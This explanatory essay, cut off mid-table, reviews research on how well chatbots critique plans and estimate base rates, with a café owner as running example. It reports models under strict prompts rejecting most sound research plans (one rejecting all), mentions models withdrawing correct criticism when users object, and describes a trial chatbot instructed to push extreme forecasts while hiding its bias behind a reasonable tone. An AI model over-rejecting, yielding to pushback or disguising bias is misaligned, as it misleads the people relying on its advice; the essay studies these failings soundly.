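Asking a model "What is wrong with this?" presupposes that something is wrong, so the model might invent a fault. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar by asking twelve models whether plans for machine learning research were sound. Each plan consisted of the hypothesis and planned experiments from a paper submitted to a major conference, without the results. Of these plans, 641 came from papers whose methods reviewers had rated as sound, and 458 came from papers whose methods reviewers had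 rated poorly.

With an ordinary prompt, the models missed most of the flawed plans. When instructed to assume that a plan was unsound unless it was clearly strong and well justified, they caught far more flawed plans but also rejected most of the sound ones.

| | Ordinary prompt: flawed plans rejected | Ordinary prompt: sound plans rejected | Strict prompt: flawed plans rejected | Strict prompt: sound plans rejected |
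|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 26% | 8% | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 5% | 94% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 3% | 72% | 34% |

The gap between the two rejection rates averaged 18 points with the ordinary prompt and 16 with the strict one. The strict prompt made the models reject more plans overall without making them better at telling good plans from bad. GPT-5.4 was the best of the twelve models at this with the ordinary prompt, but with the strict prompt it rejected all 1,099 plans, which made its verdict useless. Some models do judge better when a user asks them to be harsh. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap grew from 25 to 39 points.

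If 20 of every 100 plans were flawed, the average model with the strict prompt would reject about 67, of which 16 would be flawed. So about 24% of the rejected plans would be flawed, barely more than the 20% expected from picking plans at random. With the ordinary prompt, the model would reject about 12 plans, of which 5 would be flawed, and miss the other 15 flawed plans. A user who has asked for harsh criticism should therefore give little weight to a negative verdict by itself and check whether the particular fault is real.

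Some of the missed flaws may not have been visible to the models, because the reviewers had read whole papers, including results that the models never saw. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the plans from the same material as the models. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers called unsound. The experiment also scored only the verdict on the whole plan, not whether the particular faults that models named were real, so a model could have rejected a bad plan for a bad reason.

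### Judging which plan is better

Whether an experiment is worth doing is more a matter of judgement than whether it can test a hypothesis, and even experts often disagree about it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models predict such judgements about research on preventing harm from AI systems. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

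From these scores, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The models had to pick the proposal that researcher preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Each model's accuracy has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion matched the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time.

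Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although Baig and colleagues place both among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure of 77% also needs care, as it covers only cases that Baig and colleagues selected because someone felt sure after talking them over. Before any discussion, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, barely above chance. When Baig and colleagues presented *TASTE* on LessWrong, a reader objected that the people had discussed their judgements and the models had not. The team conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' preferences could themselves be wrong.

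The models made one mistake that matters for ordinary advice. They focused on how well each proposal answered its question, such as how to anticipate a certain kind of attack, although the instructions told both people and models not to. This seemed to drive 42% of the models' choices when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. After the researchers removed the question, accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 points. In the same way, if the café owner asks which of two marketing plans is better, a model may pick the one that best answers her question and never mention that neither matters if the landlord can end the lease in a year.

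Models show much better research judgement when they can see experimental results. In Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), a model designed a series of experiments on each of eight AI research problems. A separate coding agent ran each experiment and reported the outcome before the model chose the next one. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human attempts using less than half the compute, although the margin of error ranges from a slight advantage to a more than fourfold one. Its predecessor, Opus 5, had scored near chance on the proposal pairs.

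Both tests concern AI research, so the subject doesn't explain the difference. The more likely reason is that a model in Sherburn's test could see a poor idea fail and try another, and its score depended on measured results. Someone deciding whether to sign a lease can't try repeatedly like this, but she might come closer by asking a chatbot to suggest cheap trials, such as running a market stall for a few weekends, instead of asking for a verdict on the whole plan.

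### From physics to everyday arguments

A model that can solve research problems in physics will probably catch the café owner's mistake about opening days, and her invalid argument about outdoor tables if she sets it out in full. Developers can train models to avoid both kinds of error because there is a right answer to check against. Most everyday arguments are less complete. "I ran a restaurant kitchen for ten years, so I can run a café's" is not strictly valid, since a café's kitchen might differ in some important way, but it is reasonable. A critic that held her to the standards of a proof would fault nearly every sentence in her plan. A useful critic has to pick out the gaps a sensible person would worry about, and a model that is good at proofs may not be good at this.

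It also needs facts she may not have given it. A physics problem usually states everything that matters or relies on published results, which models seem to have memorised remarkably well. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 50 physics problems even without web access. But memorised text won't include the fact that the previous tenant of her shop left because of the damp.

Chandra and colleagues point out that in physics, their own field, someone has to choose a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation before there is anything to calculate. In their experience, AI agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard, and the new problems the agents propose are full of details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues present this as an impression that they could not measure. The one problem GPT-6 Astra failed even with web access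 was also the least tidy. The model had to work out which equation had produced a given curve, and the intended solution relied on a loose reading of the question.

Evidence from ordinary office work supports this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The tasks involved more than criticising arguments, so a model could fail them and still be a good critic. But the results show that high scores on tests with clear answers can overstate how well a model handles work that has no clear answers.

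Before relying on a chatbot's criticism, the café owner could test it on two old plans, one that worked and one that failed for a reason that was visible at the time. She could ask about both in the same words, without revealing what happened. If the chatbot reports three "critical flaws" in each, it may find fault with every plan, and she has reason to give less weight to the flaws it finds in her next one. Two plans are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. She should also watch what happens when she argues back, because a model may withdraw a correct criticism if the user objects.

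## Recalling a base rate

When the café owner asks how often cafés like hers fail, the chatbot has to supply a fact of its own. It must decide which cafés are like hers and what counts as failing, recall a figure from training or find one on the web, and state a number. She usually sees only the number, and can't tell from it whether the chatbot made a mistake at any of these steps.

### Choosing which cases to count

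Suppose 200 cafés opened in her county six years ago and 80 of them closed within five years, a failure rate of 40%. Owners who had already run a café opened 20 of the 200, and 4 of those closed, a rate of 20%. If she has run a café before, she could defend using either figure. The 20% comes from owners more like her, but 4 closures out of 20 would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 8% to 42%. The 40% is more precise, but it comes mostly from beginners.

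The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this "the problem of the reference class" in 1949. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes him but argues that it isn't really a problem, because people construct probabilities, and different constructions naturally give different numbers. That may be right, but then the owner needs to know which construction produced the number she was given.

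Chatbots often make this choice without saying so. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but that several models gave one answer as if it applied across the UK when the rules differ between its four nations. A café owner in Scotland might similarly get a survival rate for England without being told.

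She can ask the model to choose reference classes openly. One prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tells the model to think of several reference classes before considering the details, estimate a rate for each, and average the rates, giving more weight to the more informative classes. The separate rates are probably more useful to the owner than the average, because they show how much the answer depends on the choice of class.

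Official sources can report different rates for the same group. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Nigerian statistics, had to use a single source for each indicator when it expanded to 54 countries, partly because the World Bank's figures for the number of children per woman differ from those in national survey reports.

### What people write about

If the chatbot answers from memory, its figure depends on what people write about. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that writers leave out what readers already assume and discuss unusual events at length. Likely events therefore appear too rarely in text and unlikely ones too often. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats Gordon and Van Durme's example that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more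 common.

A cause of death's share of media coverage can differ greatly from its share of deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* compares the two for the United States in 2023. According to Peter Attia's *What really matters for reducing your risk of death*, homicide accounted for less than 1% of the deaths in the comparison but 42% to 52% of the stories. Terrorism killed 16 people and accounted for up to 18% of the coverage. Estimating homicide's share of deaths by counting articles would give a figure more than forty times too high.

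News coverage also depends on where an event happens. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a disaster in Africa has to kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in US media. Some of the records researchers use to correct for this bias share it. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) takes its counts of violent events from a standard database of armed conflict, which draws partly on news reports and misses more events in countries where the media have less access.

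*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) bases a general account of model errors on this mismatch. It starts from the fact that anyone who judges how common something is works from a sample. For a model, the sample is its training text, narrowed further by the prompt. A model that reproduces the patterns in that sample very accurately will still give a wrong answer if the sample is unrepresentative, because nothing in the model checks how the sample came about and corrects for it. Learning a skewed sample better makes the model reproduce the skew more closely. The term "metacognitive myopia" comes from research on people, who also use information well while ignoring where it came from.

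Scholten and colleagues list base-rate neglect as one of five symptoms of this myopia. Their account explains why such errors should occur but doesn't predict how large they will be. They may also underrate models, since the training text includes mortality tables and articles about media bias as well as crime stories. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, 2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects, which writers rarely mention. Earlier studies had found that small models exaggerated the bias in the text, but they found that the very large models of the time, such as GPT-3, overcame some forms of it. The colour of a banana is easier to get right than a base rate for cafés, though, because few people have a reason to write that a banana is blue.

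### Diagnosis by counting words

One way to find out how much a model relies on text frequency is to test how well text frequency performs alone. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Counting Clues* with 719 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each describing a patient and offering five diagnoses.

GPT-4o picked out five clues from each description, such as "double vision" or "drooping eyelid", without seeing a request for a diagnosis. The researchers then counted how often each diagnosis appeared in Dolma, the public collection of text used to train a small model called OLMo, and how often it appeared near each clue. They scored each diagnosis with a simple form of Bayes' rule:

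score = (mentions of the diagnosis ÷ size of the collection) × (share of those mentions near clue 1) × … × (share near clue 5).

The first factor takes the place of the base rate, but it measures how much people write about a disease, which may have little to do with how many people have it.

Counting got 46.7% of the questions right, and OLMo got 44.1%. Guessing would get 20%. LLaMA 65B, a larger model, scored slightly higher than counting in a public imitation of its training text, 47.0% to 44.5%.

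OLMo and the counting method reached similar scores largely by answering different questions correctly, so the models weren't necessarily just counting words. Both methods were right on the same question 24.8% of the time, barely more than the 20.6% expected if their successes had been unrelated. Still, a score like OLMo's on such an exam is weak evidence that a model can reason about probabilities, because a method with no medical knowledge beyond word counts can match it. Both language models are also weak by current standards. The exam also can't show whether a model knows how common diseases are, because examiners choose cases for what they teach, and a rare disease may well appear more often in the exam than in a clinic.

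### Estimates compared with real cases

A better test is to ask for the rates themselves, but a model may have memorised any rate that is in print. To avoid this, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) built *OpenEstimate* from 178 statistics, most of them unlikely to have been published, which they calculated from job adverts, company finance records and a US health survey. Some statistics covered a whole dataset, and others covered a group defined by up to three randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average funding raised by non-technology companies outside the US with more than ten employees. The researchers kept a condition only if it moved the average by at least 5%, so a model that ignored the reference class would lose accuracy.

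The models had to give a probability distribution by choosing a normal, lognormal or beta curve and setting its centre and width. The researchers compared the centre with an estimate from a few real cases drawn at random from the same group. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two Llama models, but dropped the smaller Llama from the main comparison because it kept confusing units.

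On average, most of the models were at least as far off as an estimate from five real cases, and some were much worse. Five cases tell you very little. If half of all cafés survive, the survival rate among five randomly chosen ones will differ from that by 19 percentage points on average.

The estimates were more useful when combined with data. The table shows how often o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than an estimate from real cases alone, both on its own and when combined with those cases.

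| | Model alone, against 5 cases | Model alone, against 30 cases | Model plus 5 cases, against 5 cases | Model plus 30 cases, against 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job adverts | 37.0% | 8.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Company finance | 50.8% | 50.8% | 69.6% | 81.6% |
| Health survey | 74.3% | 37.8% | 70.4% | 50.4% |

Estimates from 30 companies were no more likely to beat the model's than estimates from five, probably because a few companies raise vast sums and a small sample usually misses them. Combining the model's estimates with the samples helped everywhere except in the health survey with 30 cases, where it made no difference.

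The café owner could combine a chatbot's estimate with local cases in the same way. If the chatbot estimates that 60% of cafés survive and she gives this the weight of five cases, it counts as three survivors out of five. If she then learns that two of five local cafés survived, her combined estimate is five out of ten, or 50%.

The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. It gave some indication of accuracy on health questions, but not reliably on questions about jobs or finance. The models also tended to guess too high. If their probabilities had been well calibrated, the true value would have fallen in the lowest quarter of a model's probability distribution 25% of the time, but it fell there more often for every model. Changing the instructions or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

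Newer models are also overconfident. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 similar questions about health, personality and jobs. Each model gave an estimate and a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. The typical error was about 23% of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve the results, so using a larger model is more likely to help.

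On percentages from the US health survey, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues think models fall back on low figures when unsure. The low answers also fit the idea that common conditions go unmentioned, but the study didn't measure how often people write about each condition. The earlier models in *OpenEstimate* tended to guess too high, so a user can't correct for the bias by always adjusting in one direction.

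Models estimate base rates much better when they are given the relevant cases. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gave models the success rates of various AI agents on computer security tests and asked them to estimate another agent's rate from its description. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. The ranges they gave were still too narrow, containing the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. A café owner who can get her council's list of openings and closures should therefore get a better estimate by giving it to the chatbot than by relying on the chatbot's memory.

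Asking several chatbots for a base rate is a weaker check than it seems, because they can agree even when there is no record of past cases to draw on. No such record exists for the existential risk from artificial intelligence, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, that range was 0% to 70%. So if chatbots agree on the failure rate of cafés, that doesn't prove the figure comes from a record.

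### Why the next word's probability is not a disease's probability

A model calculates a probability for every possible next word, but this measures how likely the word is to come next in the text, so it can't simply be read as a base rate. Suppose a model is given a patient's details and the question "Does the patient have sepsis? A. Yes. B. No." Rewording the question can change the probability of "A", and so can a tendency to choose the first option, but neither affects the patient's chance of having sepsis.

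*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre. Doctors had reviewed the records and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an irregular heartbeat in 16% and heart failure in 11%. The researchers gave two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results. They recorded the probability each model assigned to "A" and also asked it to state a percentage.

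They measured how often a patient with the disease got a higher probability than a patient without it. Random guessing would score 50%. The next-word probabilities scored 49.9% on average and the stated percentages 50.9%, so neither was useful for telling who was ill.

The next-word probabilities were between 32.3% and 33.7% for every patient. For sepsis, the average gap between predicted and actual rates was 7 points, but only because the true rate of 43% was fairly close to 33%. For heart failure, the gap was 21 points with one model and 25 with the other. The stated percentages were less stable. Llama's figures for heart failure were off by 77 points on average, but by 1 point when the description included the patient's sex. Sex does affect the risk of heart failure, but far too little to explain that change.

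The models' internal numbers contained information about the patients that neither the next word nor the stated percentage reflected. When the researchers fed those numbers into an ordinary statistical classifier, it predicted sepsis almost as well as a classifier trained on the original records. However, the classifiers had an advantage because they learned from other patients at the same hospital and so could detect its unusually high rate of sepsis. The language models had to guess what kind of hospital ward it was, which is the reference class problem again. Both language models are also old now, and the result may not hold for current ones.

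More recent work finds next-word probabilities more useful than stated percentages, at least for known facts. In *Depth or Description?*, Sengupta (2026) tested four models small enough to run locally. When they stated a percentage about a known fact, it was 0 or 100 on 89% to 99% of requests, which leaves no room for doubt when the model is wrong. Sengupta scored the answers with log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily (lower is better). The stated percentages scored 0.51, hardly better than the 0.57 from giving the base rate every time. The next-word probabilities, pooled across the models and rescaled, scored 0.30. But Sengupta concludes that even these are worth only a few labelled examples, close to the five cases in *OpenEstimate*.

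The result suggests that a stated percentage often shows which answer the model has picked, but gives little information about how sure it should be. Most users see only this percentage, because chatbots don't normally display the probabilities they assign to words. The questions had definite answers, though, so the result doesn't mean that a chatbot will tell the café owner her chance of failure is 0% or 100%.

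### Looking the figure up

A chatbot that can search the web doesn't need to rely on memory, but it still has to find the right table and copy the right number. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found that chatbots often give official statistics that look reasonable but are wrong. In one test, described in Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026), the researchers asked ChatGPT for the growth rates of the seven largest advanced economies from 2018 to 2025, using the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. It was right 34% of the time when they repeated the request within one conversation, and 17% of the time when they started a new conversation for each request.

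Uploading the report did not help: accuracy was 14%. The researchers tried this only five times, so the drop from 17% means little, but a user would expect a large improvement from giving the chatbot the source. The IMF's own solution is to have the model write a query to an official database, which returns the published figure, so the model interprets the question but cannot make up the number.

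Searching can even make an estimate worse. In a small preliminary test by Hobor and colleagues, letting some models search the web brought their answers closer to the truth on only 40% of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error more than doubled. Only GPT-5.2 seemed to improve, possibly by chance. Hobor and colleagues suggest that searching disrupts models that already know a subject well. Alternatively, the searches may have found rates for the wrong groups, since the researchers had chosen statistics that nobody had published in that exact form. The café owner faces the same risk if she asks about independent cafés in a small town and the nearest published figure covers all restaurants in the country.

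A figure can also be correct but out of date. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented old information as current. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that the period a figure covers, later revisions and notes on method can all be lost between a statistical office and a chatbot's user. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) examined 7,078 short explanations that a GPT-5 agent gave for its estimates of US economic figures. Of these, 56.2% named an official statistical agency, but only 12.1% identified which release of the data the agent had used, even though an early estimate of growth can differ noticeably from the revised one.

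Citations help only if the user opens them. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked the cited claims in long research reports written by AI agents. Between 39% and 59% of claims passed for OpenAI's models, and 77% passed for Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate model. Models that cited more sources tended to be less accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no clear link between citation rate and accuracy across six chatbots answering questions about the news. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time.

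The pages that a search finds may contain bad numbers, and models aren't good at detecting them. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models weigh conflicting sources. Adding valid statistics to a source that described a sound method made the models favour it more. Adding impossible statistics instead had about 74% as much effect. An article that gives a precise but invented failure rate for cafés could therefore influence a model more than an honest one that gives no figure.

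The owner can catch many of these mistakes by asking the chatbot for the number of cafés the rate is based on, the place and years it covers, what counted as a failure, and a link to the original source. Then she should open the link and check that the rate is there. If it isn't, she is better off treating the chatbot's answer as a rough guess and finding out what happened to five nearby cafés.

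## Using a base rate in a calculation or a forecast

A correct base rate does the café owner little good if her chatbot then gives it too little weight. Bayes' rule gives the base rate its full weight. Raising the prior odds to a power, a, describes a reasoner who gives it less:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × likelihood ratio.

When a = 1, this is Bayes' rule. When a = 0, the base rate has no effect, because any number to the power of 0 is 1. In the earlier disease test example, the prior odds were 1 to 99 and a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 10.

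| Weight on the base rate (a) | Posterior odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 0.5 | about 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The error shrinks as the base rate gets closer to 50%. If 30% of cafés succeed and the owner's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, the right answer is 56%, but a reasoner with a = 0.5 gets 66%. At a base rate of 50%, the prior odds are 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so the value of a makes no difference. A test in which half the cases are positive therefore can't detect base-rate neglect.

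The formula can also be used to estimate a in the classic experiments with people. The typical answer to the cab problem, 80%, fits a = 0. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem about engineers and lawyers, the average answer rose only from 50% to 55%, which fits an a of about 0.12.

A single answer is not enough to work out the weight. Someone who answers 50% in the disease example may have given the base rate half its weight, or may have given it full weight while believing that the test is ten times stronger than it is. Changing only the base rate and asking again can tell these apart. The café owner can do this with a chatbot by describing her plan in two separate conversations, saying in one that 50% of similar cafés succeed and in the other that 10% do. If the chatbot answers 75% in the first, it should answer 25% in the second. An answer of 60% in the second would mean a weight of about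 0.3.

### Textbook problems

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 sixteen questions about human biases, 100 times each. Ten concerned beliefs, and one of those tested base-rate neglect with a problem from Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 paper. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer every time. Claude 3 Opus never did, although only 10% of its answers matched the usual human mistake. Models were improving quickly in this period. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did so on all ten.

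But 100 right answers to one question are evidence about only that question. Psychologists have been writing about it for fifty years, so a model could get it right by recalling the discussion.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used less famous material. One part of the test has thousands of short workplace scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a marketing manager estimates the chance that a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. The second version adds that another company's similar line recently did well. Adding such a detail changed the answers of the three models, all from 2024, by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

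These small shifts are hard to interpret. The averages cover 30 biases, only one of which is base-rate neglect, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. Some of the movement may also be reasonable, since a competitor's success is weak evidence that customers want the product. Telling the models to think carefully and rely on objective facts made their answers match those for the version without the added detail slightly less often.

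A test in medical genetics gives better evidence on whether models depend on familiar questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 multiple-choice questions from a published exam guide and 50 newly written ones, all in both English and Turkish. The models got 98.4% of the published questions right and 97.0% of the new ones. GPT-3.5 had scored 68.2% on comparable material in an earlier study. The new questions cover the same standard knowledge, so memory may still have helped, but the models clearly did not need to have seen the exact question.

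Of the 1,000 answers, 23 were wrong, and five of those were to one question that needed Bayes' rule. It was about a woman whose mother carried Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Women can carry the disease without being ill, and each son of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting it. The woman had a 50% chance of being a carrier, based on her mother's status alone, but she also had three healthy sons. The probability that all three sons would be healthy is 1/8 if she is a carrier and practically 1 if she is not. Her odds of being a carrier therefore fall from 1:1 to 1:8, a probability of 11%. The question was attempted ten times, and all five wrong answers were the same option.

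Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues take this as a sign that multistep Bayesian reasoning remains a weakness. One question is weak evidence for that, especially as "What is the smallest human chromosome?" produced just as many errors. The prior was 50%, where the formula's weight has no effect, so the mistake can't be base-rate neglect in the formula's sense. The models must have used the wrong prior, misjudged what three healthy sons show, or got the arithmetic wrong. Having a separate program do the arithmetic would prevent only the last of these errors, because the program can't choose the right numbers to put in.

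Outside textbooks, a description of the setting often supplies the base rate. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written descriptions of 322 cases from a quiz for radiologists. The model offered three possible diagnoses for each case, and the right one was among them 64.9% of the time. When the researchers added that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases are more likely than usual, accuracy rose to 70.2%. When they told the model that it was a family doctor seeing a patient in a clinic, accuracy fell to 59.9%.

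This model, from 2024, did adjust to base rates that nobody had stated as numbers. The experiment can't show whether it adjusted by the right amount, and the instruction about the clinic also changed the model's role from physician to family doctor. But it does show that a user can make an answer worse by describing the setting wrongly. If the café owner calls her plan "a restaurant", she may get an estimate based on restaurants.

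### Weighing scientific evidence

Textbook problems supply the likelihood ratio or the facts needed to work it out, but in most real decisions someone has to judge how strong the evidence is. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this judgment with 96,000 hypotheses from biology, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. For each hypothesis, the model read up to 16 results from related experiments and gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. The answer came from another experiment whose result the model did not see.

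OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were useful for ranking hypotheses. Given one true and one false hypothesis, they would assign the higher probability to the true one about 74% and 75% of the time, respectively. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

A model can rank hypotheses well and still score badly if its probabilities are all too low. Suppose it gives every true hypothesis 30% and every false one 10%. The ranking is perfect, but the squared errors are 0.49 for the true hypotheses and 0.01 for the false ones, which average 0.25. The probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were also systematically too low, but less severely.

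Part of the reason may be that the models assumed a different base rate. Igoe and colleagues had selected the hypotheses so that half were true, whereas the original data were unbalanced. If most drugs don't affect most genes, a low starting probability is sensible for such hypotheses in general and wrong only for this selection, which is another example of the reference class problem. When the researchers told the models to start from 50%, the models' probabilities matched the outcomes somewhat better but their ranking of the hypotheses got worse, so stating the prior evidently changed more than the starting point.

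The models also tended to overreact to new results. Igoe and colleagues found that, on average, results moved a model's odds further than they should have, judging by which hypotheses turned out to be true. In a single answer, this looks the same as base-rate neglect, because overweighting the evidence and underweighting the prior both push the answer towards the evidence.

Further training helped more than instructions. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B, on hypotheses with known answers, penalising it for inaccurate probabilities. The best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time, ahead of both much larger models. It improved partly by learning about the field. A version trained on two areas of biology and tested on a third kept between 26% and 70% of the full version's performance on the Brier score, depending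 on the area. Its probabilities were still at about the right level, but it was much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

Rescaling a model's probabilities to fit past outcomes is cheaper than training the model. This brought the calibration of the untrained models close to that of the trained one, without changing their rankings. It requires a record of earlier estimates and their outcomes. A bank that lends to hundreds of cafés may have such a record, but someone opening her first café does not.

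### A careful assistant and a biased one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) ran the main trial of whether advice based on base rates improves people's own estimates, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023 they asked people recruited online to forecast the end-of-year figures for an American stock index, migrant arrivals in Europe by sea, the Bitcoin network's computing power (its "hash rate"), commercial flights in operation, new AI papers on a research website, and the dollar-rouble exchange rate. Participants could consult a chatbot while forecasting, and the best forecasters had a chance of winning $100. The analysis covered 991 people.

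The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models available, without web access. The researchers told one of these to behave like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It had to start with similar past events and their base rates, adjust for the particular case, give arguments on both sides and state its uncertainty. They told the other to ignore base rates, comparison cases and track records, take an extreme position, and hide all this behind a reasonable tone. The control group used the third chatbot, which ran on an older, much weaker model and had instructions not to make forecasts.

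Schoenegger and colleagues measured how far each forecast was from the outcome, limited the influence of extreme errors, and put the errors from all six questions on a common scale so that they could average them. They also scored the median forecast of each group, because combining many people's forecasts usually cancels some of their errors.

| Error (lower is better) | Control | Careful assistant | Biased assistant |
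|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the careful assistant reduced individual error by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is surprising because when the researchers asked the two assistants directly for forecasts, the careful one was closer on every question. Its forecast for migrant arrivals was 20% too high, while the biased assistant's was 471% too high.

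The question about Bitcoin's hash rate explains part of the puzzle. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate, which runs to hundreds of millions of units, with the price of a bitcoin, which was in the tens of thousands of dollars, so their forecasts were far too low. The biased assistant encouraged extreme forecasts, which on this question happened to push its users in the right direction, upward. Their median forecast was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups.

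Without this question, the careful assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers had good reason to think the question had not worked as intended, but they decided to drop it only after seeing the data, which can make a weak pattern look strong. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Results also varied by question, with users of the careful assistant more accurate on migrants, AI papers and the rouble, and users of the biased one more accurate on the stock index, Bitcoin and flights.

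Base-rate advice can't have caused most of the gain. Even without the Bitcoin question, the assistant told to ignore base rates produced about 70% of the improvement that the careful assistant did. Both assistants used a stronger model that would discuss numbers. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that this discussion made people think harder. A simpler possibility is that many participants had no idea how many commercial flights there are in a day, and even a biased estimate gave them the right order of magnitude. The biased assistant's forecast for flights was 46% too high, yet its users' error was less than a tenth of the control group's.

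The remaining 30% or so, if it is real, came from differences between the two sets of instructions. They differed in several ways besides base rates, including how much uncertainty to express and whether to give both sides, so the trial can't show which difference helped. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better or worse alone.

When the Bitcoin question is excluded, the biased assistant made individuals more accurate than the control group but made the group's median less accurate. This is probably because the control group's errors went in different directions and largely cancelled out, while an assistant that gives everyone similar advice pushes them all in the same direction. A committee whose members have each consulted the same chatbot may have this problem, although the careful assistant did not cause it here.

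### Prompts that mention base rates

Adding a single sentence to a prompt should make less difference than a whole page of forecasting advice, which made only a modest one. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* compared 37 short additions with a plain request for a probability. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 yes-or-no questions about December 2024, which was after their training data ended. Their average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, not much better than answering 50% every time.

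| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
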